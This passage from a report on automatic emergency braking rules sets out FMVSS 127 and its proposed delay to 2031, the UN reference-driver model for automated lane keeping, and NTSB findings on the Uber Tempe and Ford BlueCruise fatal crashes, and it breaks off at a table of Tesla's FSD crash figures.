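Two tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, AEB must not add more than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver. These situations are well-known causes of error for radar and cameras, but a system that passes both tests can still brake unnecessarily for a bridge or a shadow.

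The standard also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, but the car may deactivate the system automatically in certain situations. A warning light must come on if a dirty sensor or a fault leaves AEB unable to meet the standard.

### The proposed delay to 2031

The standard's compliance date is 1 September 2029, with a further year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 1 September 2031 and 1 September 2032. The document is a notice of proposed rulemaking, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. The public has 60 days from the notice's publication to comment, and the existing dates remain the legal deadlines until the agency issues a final rule.

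The evidence is a set of preliminary tests on 2025 models, which NHTSA says indicate that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures, such as how many cars the agency tested, how many failed or how fast they were going when they hit. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

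Two years earlier, the same agency had argued that progress was fast. It cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which 10 percent of 2023 models and 56 percent of 2024 models avoided a stationary car in every run. One car in NHTSA's own research had met nearly all the requirements years ahead of the deadline, and it cost less than the average new car. But the Alliance pointed out that even that car hit the target in some runs of the hardest test.

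The two accounts are compatible, because the IIHS test is run in daylight at up to 70 km/h. Cars can improve quickly on that test and still fail at 100 km/h or in the dark. But NHTSA also knew in 2024 that no car passed every test, and it said then that the law allowed it to force technology forward. A poor result in 2025, four years before the deadline, is to be expected under such a rule. It would justify a delay only if cars were improving too slowly to comply by 2029, and one round of tests without published figures cannot show that.

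Chase, of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary. She finds it remarkable that so large an industry could not meet the requirements with three years remaining and more than five years' notice in all. She also warns against weakening the standard itself, which could happen because the proposal invites comments on whether the requirements are practicable and on the danger of unexpected braking.

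If the standard eventually saves 362 lives a year, as the agency estimates, each year's new cars account for about that many over their time on the road. By this rough estimate, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths, and fewer if many carmakers meet the standard early.

The industry is also contesting the standard in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) petitioned a federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and it was still on hold in 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

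### The reference driver in Regulation 157

AEB rules specify speeds and targets. Rules of this kind cannot cover a system that does all the driving, because nobody can list every situation it will meet. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, therefore introduced a general standard for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. They must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. The regulation at first allowed these systems to drive only up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

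The regulation represents this driver with a mathematical model, the reference driver, whose reactions are fixed. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane from the side. Because vehicles always wander a little, the model treats the movement as a possible cut-in only once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The reference driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

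If a car is travelling at 60 km/h in dense traffic and a vehicle doing 20 km/h starts to move in front of it, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second.

| What the reference driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s | 4.4 m |
| Reacts | 0.75 s | 8.3 m |
| Brakes with increasing force | 0.6 s | 6.2 m |
| Brakes at full force until the speeds match | 1.2 s | 5.1 m |
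| Total | 2.9 s | About 24 m |

If the gap is 25 metres when the other vehicle begins to cut in, the reference driver avoids a crash, and the automation must too. At 20 metres, the reference driver hits the other vehicle at a speed difference of about 28 km/h, and the model classes the crash as unpreventable.

Software could often prevent a crash that a human driver could not. With the same brakes and a total reaction time of half a second, a car would need only 17 metres to avoid it. A standard based on human drivers therefore allows crashes at distances between 17 and 24 metres that a faster machine could avoid.

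The first version of the regulation also has a formula for cut-ins, which resembles the one for the last moment to brake:

time to collision = closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The car must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is longer than the formula's value and the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the formula gives 1.28 seconds, or 14 metres. Adding the 0.72 seconds of visible movement gives 2 seconds, or 22 metres, which is close to the reference driver's 24 metres.

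### Does the reference driver have AEB?

The regulation's driver model in effect includes AEB, but this makes almost no difference. The regulation describes the model as an attentive driver whose car has driver assistance. Once the vehicle that cut in is fully in front, the permitted deceleration rises from 0.774 g to 0.85 g, which is the kind of extra braking that AEB supplies. Even if the stronger braking were available from the start, it would shorten the distance needed in the example by only 0.7 metres.

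The model leaves out AEB's other advantage, that it can start braking before the driver does. Suppose an object appears in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver with the reference driver's delays needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking and hits the object at almost full speed. AEB can still avoid the collision if it starts braking at least 0.86 seconds before impact, which leaves about a third of a second to detect and confirm the object.

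When a stationary queue is in plain view, however, an attentive driver does better than AEB that only just meets the UN minimum. The driver sees the queue from far away and stops without difficulty, while the AEB may brake from 60 km/h and still hit it at 35 km/h. Regulation 157 reflects this by requiring the automation to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or road user at any speed at which it is allowed to drive. From 130 km/h, even full braking on a dry road has to begin about 81 metres away.

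An automated car can therefore match the reference driver in every case and still fail the minimum set by the AEB tests, because it hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car when AEB would have stopped. A car that passes every AEB test can still fall well short of a careful driver on the motorway, so a regulator who wants both kinds of protection has to require both standards.

Regulation 157 does one thing for motorcyclists that neither AEB rule does. Its track tests include a stationary powered two-wheeler in the car's lane.

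### Checking the reference driver against real ones

A reference driver is useful only if it resembles competent and careful people. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Pierluigi Olleja, Gustav Markkula and Jonas Bärgman, 2024) compares driver models from Regulation 157 with how people respond to cut-ins, to assess how competent and careful the models are.

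Near-crashes are particularly informative for such a comparison because a real person avoided a crash in every one. If a model crashes in the same situation, it is less capable than that person, and an automated car could make the same mistake and still look as good as the legal driver. A single near-crash would prove little, since the person may have been lucky or unusually skilled, but a model that crashed in many of them would be a poor minimum standard for automated cars.

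These assumptions also make the model likely to differ from people. It only brakes, although a person might steer away or sound the horn. It responds only after the other vehicle has drifted a fixed distance, while an experienced driver may already have lifted off the accelerator after seeing an indicator or a gap closing in the next lane. But the reference driver is never tired and never looks at a phone, which makes it better than the average driver over a long journey.

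The regulation's later version includes a second model that addresses part of the problem. This model continuously rates how risky the gap is and brakes gently before the situation becomes an emergency. Companies also write their own benchmarks. Waymo, for example, has developed a reference driver.

### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway driving. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two texts that cover automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. The texts have similar content but belong to different treaties.

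Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so a carmaker that wins approval in one member country can sell the car in the others that apply the regulation. The global technical regulation comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, and does not bind a carmaker until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text, and to tell the forum why if it decides it cannot.

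The vote took place on 24 June, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation should take effect in about a month, but the United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July 2026, calls the text of Regulation 185 a draft. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the member countries object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. Regulation 185 can therefore become law at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

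Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Carmakers have to show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Most of the work lies in documents and processes:

- an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product
- evidence that the test environments, including simulators, are credible
- a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk
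- monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road
- a recorder for safety-relevant data

In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). They cover a wide range of situations. When an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, the other experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

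A safety case can cover situations that no test protocol contains, which is a great advantage for a car that drives in a city. But it gives the carmaker more say over what counts as proof. Two companies could support the same claim with reference drivers whose reaction times differ by half a second, and an authority would have to notice the difference. A short list of tests that every system must pass, such as stopping wherever AEB stops, would make the safety case easier to check without replacing it.

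### Must AEB stay on while the automation drives?

UN Regulation 171 bans supervised driving automation from suppressing a car's AEB, which makes that AEB a legal minimum. Tesla has an exemption from the regulation for FSD (Supervised) in Europe. The ban preserves whatever AEB the car has, so it protects people around the car more when that AEB is good. A car that only just meets Regulation 152 may have no AEB above 60 km/h.

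The UN position is less clear for automated driving systems. The new rules hold the automation to the standard of a competent driver, which does not depend on a separate AEB system. National law may still require a car to have AEB, but a country could reasonably let the automation do the emergency braking instead.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a supplement to Regulation 152 adds three paragraphs of special provisions for vehicles with an automated driving system, and adds bicycles to the regulation's statement of scope. The new paragraphs, 5.4.4.1 to 5.4.4.3, are in the same part of the regulation as the rules on deactivating AEB, so they probably govern whether AEB may be inactive, or behave differently, while the automation drives. GRVA sent the supplement to the June session, where the forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 regulations to adapt them to automated vehicles.

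A sensible reason to allow an exception is that a separate AEB system can interrupt a manoeuvre that the automation has planned correctly. But the exception should apply only if the automation avoids any collision that AEB would have avoided.

American law currently requires neither AEB nor automated driving that performs as well as AEB. From 2029 or 2031, FMVSS 127 will require all passenger cars to have AEB that works at any speed from 10 to 145 km/h. The requirement makes no distinction between human and automated driving, so a supervised car such as a Tesla and a robotaxi will both need compliant AEB. The standard does not repeat its track tests with the automation on, so it will ensure that these cars have AEB but not that their automation can pass the same tests.

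FMVSS 127 is harder to apply to cars without pedals. Some of its tests need a robot to press the brake pedal, and it requires a warning to the driver, but these cars have no driver. NHTSA is rewriting several older standards for such cars. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). The proposal covers a car's ability to stop when its software commands it to, but not the software's ability to detect when it should stop. FMVSS 127 will probably need similar changes to suit these vehicles.

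A carmaker can also apply for an exemption. One legal ground is that the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. Once ordinary cars have to meet FMVSS 127, the vehicles that comply will have good AEB, and the exemption test will be close to the crash-rate floor. Until then, the comparison is with cars that the law does not require to have AEB, although nearly all new ones have it.

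### NHTSA's planned tests of automated driving

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead relies on compulsory crash reports and on its power to order recalls of defective vehicles, though a recall comes only after something has gone wrong. From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving systems that a driver supervises. According to NHTSA, follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The crash counts do not show which kind of system is safer because they do not include distances driven.

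On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving. According to the government's regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies", things that an automated car must be able to do, and an objective, practicable and repeatable way to test each one. For each competency, it also wants measures that predict safety and track it on the road. The agenda scheduled the first step, a request for public comment, for October 2026.

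Morrison told Bloomberg News that he wanted the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026)). If both timetables hold, the country will have driving tests for robotaxis before its AEB tests apply to family cars. A delay seems more likely, because the agency has under three years to propose the tests, consider comments and settle the details, and carmakers would then need time to comply.

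AEB could not fix most of the failures that prompted the plan. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway driving after some had driven through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and driverless cars from several companies got in the way of emergency crews. Bloomberg News describes these as situations that human drivers commonly handle. An AEB test would miss nearly all of these failures because a car can, for example, illegally pass a stopped school bus when no collision is imminent.

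American law has carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a federal standard has to be objective enough for a company to know with certainty whether its car complies. Morrison says this is his aim. Such a standard fits poorly with the UN approach, in which an authority weighs a safety case. This mismatch may explain why the agency voted for the global regulation in June while continuing to write its own tests.

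NHTSA could test the emergency braking of automated driving systems almost immediately. FMVSS 127 already specifies the targets, speeds, gaps and lighting, and carmakers have argued over the details. The agency could repeat those tests with the automation driving and again require that the vehicle avoid contact. It would need to add a motorcycle target, which the standard lacks, and a way to keep the automation from avoiding the test by slowing down or failing to engage on a test track.

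## Two cases in which automation did not stop the car: Uber and Ford

When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, no federal standard covered the car's automation or its emergency braking. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with AEB that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had added its own experimental automated driving system, and Volvo's AEB was off whenever that system was driving. KPBS (2019) reported that Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the street, away from any crosswalk. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show on her phone.

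In 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, Ford's supervised driving automation, ran into stationary vehicles on American motorways and killed three people. Their AEB was on but never braked, so the question is whether it could have stopped the cars at all, whereas in the Uber case it is whether AEB would have saved Herzberg had it been on.

### How Uber's system tracked Herzberg

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

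| Seconds before impact | Speed of car | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
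| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. With the brakes assumed earlier, a car at that speed needs about 26 metres to stop, and nothing blocked the view. The system failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions partly on the type of object, and whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and treated unknown objects as stationary. A much simpler program that only recorded her position would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

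Contrary to IIHS's account of the crash, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians. Uber's test drivers said they regularly met people crossing this way, and Uber trained the drivers for it.

### Why the car did not brake

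At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, the plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, a concern that also makes AEB brake late.

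The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. It slowed only from 70 to 65 km/h, in preparation for a right turn at the next junction. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked only after the impact.

Removing the delay would probably not have made the car brake hard, because Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase by more than 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Under those limits, a car at 70 km/h must start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It needs about 40 metres to stop, and the car had about 22 metres left when the system registered the emergency.

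Uber's rules also prohibited hard braking when it could only make a crash less severe, whereas AEB brakes even when it is too late to stop. By the same calculation, ordinary full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 27 km/h. The NTSB concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

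That left the operator as the main safeguard. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again only about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and its contributing factors included Uber's poor safety management and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators.

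### Why Volvo's AEB was off

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems sent one.

Both problems were real, but the companies solved them within nine months. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority. Volvo's AEB now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph (72 km/h), so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

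The equipment floor requires AEB, or something at least as good, to stay active, so it would have ruled out Uber's original arrangement. Uber could have met the requirement by solving the radar and brake problems before testing on public roads, or by giving its own system braking as capable as Volvo's.

### Volvo's simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its AEB on, changing Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

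In the simulation, the car detected Herzberg as a hazard at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began emergency braking at 1.4 seconds. That was only just in time, because a car travelling at 70 km/h must start braking about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop. In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough to give Herzberg time to walk clear.

The simulation is good evidence that the car would have had enough room to prevent the crash, or make it far less severe, if it had recognised her at 50 metres. Volvo also assumed that the operator did nothing, although a warning at 2.5 seconds might have made the operator look up sooner.

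But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulation cannot show that they would have recognised a woman in dark clothes pushing a bicycle at night, which Uber's system had failed to do. Volvo also modelled Herzberg as walking in a straight line at a constant pace. The car's video shows her looking towards it about a second before impact, and someone who sees a car coming may stop or step back. Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possible movements, and nobody knows how likely each one was, so 17 successes do not mean an 85 percent chance of survival.

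The car was also close to the limit of Volvo's system, which was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. The car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when AEB would have had to act. The system's specified maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian was 28 mph, which would leave an impact at about 15 mph. The simulated impacts were slower than that, so either the specification understated the system's braking or the simulation somewhat overstated it.

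Track tests remove part of the doubt about the sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, recreated the crash with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier Euro NCAP tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of AEB, travelling at up to 60 km/h, avoided an adult crossing the road. The evidence makes it likely that, with AEB, the car would have missed Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed, though it does not prove that AEB would have prevented the crash.

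Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The simulation is weaker evidence of general safety, because Uber's engineers already knew which case the earlier software had failed. It does show that the original car would have had ample time to brake gently if its software had used the sensor data well.

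### The two BlueCruise crashes

The two Ford crashes happened at night, eight days apart, and each involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. The details below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (31 March 2026).

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
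| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h, for roadworks |
| Stationary vehicles | Honda CR-V in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra behind a Toyota Prius in the left lane |
| Clear view of the road ahead | About 400 m, or 12 seconds | At least 160 m, or 5 seconds, if no traffic was in the way |
| People killed | Driver of the Honda | Drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |

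In Philadelphia, the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra as its driver was getting out. In San Antonio, investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, though its driver had a very high blood alcohol level. In both cities, another driver had just swerved around the stationary vehicles, but the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

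### What cruise control and AEB did

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control for its normal braking. Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), to avoid the risk of braking for signs, bridges and other fixed objects. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Both cars were travelling faster than this limit. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, and BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph (129 km/h).

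The Dutch track tests showed that cruise control can respond to stationary cars at such speeds. But a test track has fewer misleading objects than a motorway, so those results do not show that Ford could have removed its cut-off without causing more needless braking.

The Mach-E's AEB had no such cut-off. According to the manual, it could detect moving and stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though darkness could impair it. It was on in both crashes, and neither driver had overridden it. But it would brake only if the combined camera and radar data gave a confidence level of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5.

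Data recorded by the Philadelphia car show that 2 seconds before impact, its system was tracking a moving car, probably the one that had just swerved. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system reported no vehicle ahead. It detected the stationary Elantra only at 0.4 seconds, when the Elantra was 15 metres away, and gave the detection a confidence of 0. The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether the driver received it.

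A lower confidence threshold would not have helped at that stage. To stop from 117 km/h, the car had to detect the Elantra much earlier and start braking about 2 seconds before impact. If AEB had commanded full braking as soon as the system detected the Elantra, the brakes would have taken only about 5 km/h off the impact speed. The Prius driver standing in the road could not have triggered pedestrian braking either, because that worked only up to 50 mph (80 km/h).

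Less is known about the San Antonio crash because the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data from it. Other data show that AEB was on and did not request braking. Based on the Honda's bulbs and police video, some of its lights were probably on, though a driver who avoided the car did not remember seeing any.

### The drivers

Neither driver braked or steered. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. At 29 seconds and again at 8 seconds before impact, BlueCruise prompted him to look at the road. In the last 5 seconds, his brief glances at the road added up to about a second at most. The car still classed him as attentive, because it raised an alarm only after a driver looked away for 5 seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

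The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. A picture taken 2 seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. Because the object was in line with the road, the monitoring system classed her, with high confidence, as attentive. She was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

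The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of each crash and linked it to overreliance on BlueCruise. The link is stronger in San Antonio, where the automation let a sober driver look away for seconds at a time. A driver as drunk as the one in Philadelphia might have crashed even without BlueCruise. In both cases, an attentive driver would have had time to react.

### Would matching AEB have helped?

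Requiring automated driving systems to do at least as well as AEB would probably have made a difference in Tempe. The car came with AEB that might well have saved Herzberg, but Uber replaced it with software that was not allowed to brake as hard or as late. To match Volvo's AEB, Uber's system would have needed different rules for emergency braking.

In the Ford crashes, matching AEB would not have helped, because the cars' own AEB did not respond. It is less clear whether Ford had designed it to respond. The manual implied that Ford had, since it set no speed limit for detecting stationary vehicles. But Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark, especially with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The NTSB likewise concluded that both crashes were probably beyond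 what the cars' AEB could do.

That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. Ford has an interest in presenting the failure as an industry-wide limit of the technology. The NTSB did not test how a Mach-E's AEB responds to a stationary car at 120 km/h at night. It noted that the Mach-E had done well in standard tests, but the fastest of those with a stationary car was at 80 km/h. A track test at motorway speed would show whether the AEB ever responds under these conditions.

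If the car in Philadelphia had been travelling at the roadworks limit of 72 km/h, it would have been within the speed range covered by AEB tests and below the cut-off for cruise control, so either system might have braked. The NTSB concluded that at that speed AEB would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

Better AEB would raise the minimum, but the American standard, FMVSS 127, guarantees little at the speeds of these crashes because it sets no limit on impact speed for cars travelling above 100 km/h. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 119 km/h would hit the stationary vehicle at about 63 km/h if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 100 km/h. According to a study cited in the NTSB's report, that lower impact speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.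 The benefit would be much less certain for the two men in Philadelphia, one of whom was standing in the road.

UN Regulation 157 is stricter, because it requires a Level 3 system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed the system is allowed to drive. If the same rule applied to BlueCruise, Ford would have to either make the system brake for stationary vehicles at 129 km/h or lower its top speed.

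### Recommendations and investigations

The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is active and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. At the time of the crashes, drivers could switch AEB off and still use BlueCruise. Keeping AEB on would protect people in other crashes, but would not have changed these two, because neither driver had switched it off.

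The recommendation to the US Department of Transportation is more relevant to the high-speed failure. It is to create guidelines for supervised automation that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Ford and NHTSA should also improve driver monitoring, so that the car detects repeated short distractions and a phone held in line with the road.

In the other two recommendations, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require better data recording and automatic crash notification. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes involving its supervised automation, three of them fatal, but the NTSB thinks NHTSA's records of such crashes are probably incomplete. A crash rate based on those records could therefore make supervised automation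 look safer than it is.

NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when the NTSB released its findings, and said it would review the recommendations, David Shepardson reported for Reuters. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the Ford drivers was impaired by alcohol. It also told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB did rule out mechanical defects in both cars, but it criticized Ford's design choices, including letting drivers switch off AEB and set cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

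## Supervised automation compared with emergency braking alone

The two BlueCruise crashes show that a car can kill people with supervised automation and AEB both switched on, but they cannot show whether drivers who use supervised automation crash more or less often than drivers who rely on AEB alone. In tests on a Dutch track, the automation clearly did better than AEB. On the road, Tesla reports large benefits based on data from its cars, while IIHS examined American crash and insurance records and found no benefit that it could confidently attribute to the automation.

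### The Dutch track test

The test by Cellina and colleagues comes close to what the test floor requires, because the same cars approached the same target with automation on and off. They tested two recent production cars at the Dutch vehicle authority's proving ground in March 2026 and published the results in November. In the AEB runs, a driver held the speed manually and left the braking to the car. In the other runs, the driver accelerated to the test speed and then switched on cruise control or the car's broader assistance system.

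| Type of run | AEB, driven by hand | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach to a stationary dummy car | 23 runs at 25–80 km/h | 26 runs at 40–120 km/h |
| Same approach at night or with the dummy to one side | 17 runs | 30 runs |
| Car in front changes lane and reveals the dummy | 9 runs at 40–80 km/h | 18 runs at 40–80 km/h |
| Total | 49 runs | 74 runs |

The published success rates favour cruise control above 40 km/h, but they cover only the standard approaches. Between 60 and 80 km/h, AEB stopped the car only a couple of times, once from 80 km/h, the highest speed at which the team felt able to test it.

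Cruise control did better partly because it often began braking earlier. AEB's warning typically sounded about 1 second before the brakes came on.

In the cruise control runs, braking harder than 5 m/s² began about 1 second before the projected impact, which is when AEB usually acts. Cruise control seldom brakes that hard, so AEB may have finished some of these stops. The team measured the cars' movement from outside, without using their internal signals, so it could not tell which system applied the brakes. The comparison is therefore probably between AEB alone and AEB with cruise control. This is still fair for the test floor, because a driver who switches on the automation normally has both.

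In a few runs, AEB failed to act at speeds that UN Regulation 152 covers. The cars did not necessarily break the rule, because the test driver swerved at the last safe point for steering, and at 60 km/h the regulation allows AEB to start braking slightly later. The team's estimates of injury risk are a worst case because they assume that a car whose AEB failed would have hit the target at full speed, when it might still have braked if the driver had not swerved.

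Unsteady driving may have contributed to the failures. The car's speed varied about six times as much in the failed AEB runs as in the successful ones, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Cellina and colleagues suspect that the cars treated the changes in speed as a sign that the driver was already reacting. If so, cruise control has an advantage simply because it holds the speed steady.

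The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the drivers' own evasive action may have caused some of the variation. The team also measured the variation from 100 to 20 metres before the dummy. A car travelling faster than about 60 km/h has to start braking more than 20 metres away to stop in time, so at higher speeds the measurement includes some of the braking.

The size of AEB's disadvantage is very uncertain because there were so few runs. AEB failed in four of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate from about 6 to 44 percent. Even if cruise control had succeeded in all 26 standard runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 11 percent.

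Combining the two cars' results could also skew the comparison. One car did 16 of the 23 standard AEB runs but only 11 of the 26 cruise control runs, so if it was worse at detecting the dummy car, the combined results make AEB look worse than it is. The team used only a dummy car as the target, so the test cannot show whether cruise control would keep its advantage with a motorcycle.

### Tesla's collision figures

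Tesla can measure how often people crash in everyday use of automation, which a track test cannot show. Its cars record mileage, collisions and whether FSD (Supervised) was on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of eight studies, uses these records to support an exemption in the European Union. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided the maker shows it is at least as safe.

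Tesla needed the exemption because FSD does not meet UN Regulation 171. The company wanted FSD to start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel, even when the car had just warned the driver to pay attention. It also wanted FSD to be allowed to exceed the regulation's limit on cornering forces and, in some cases, the speed limit.

The main study covers North America from January to October 2025. It counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed. Cars using FSD drove 1.9 billion miles and had 382 major collisions. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which include AEB, drove 25 billion miles and had 12,668. A third group, mostly early Teslas without those features, drove 161 million miles and had 189. The table gives major collisions per 100 million miles.

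| Road | FSD (Supervised) | By hand, with active safety features | By hand, without them | Reduction with FSD, compared with active safety features | Reduction with FSD, compared with cars without them |
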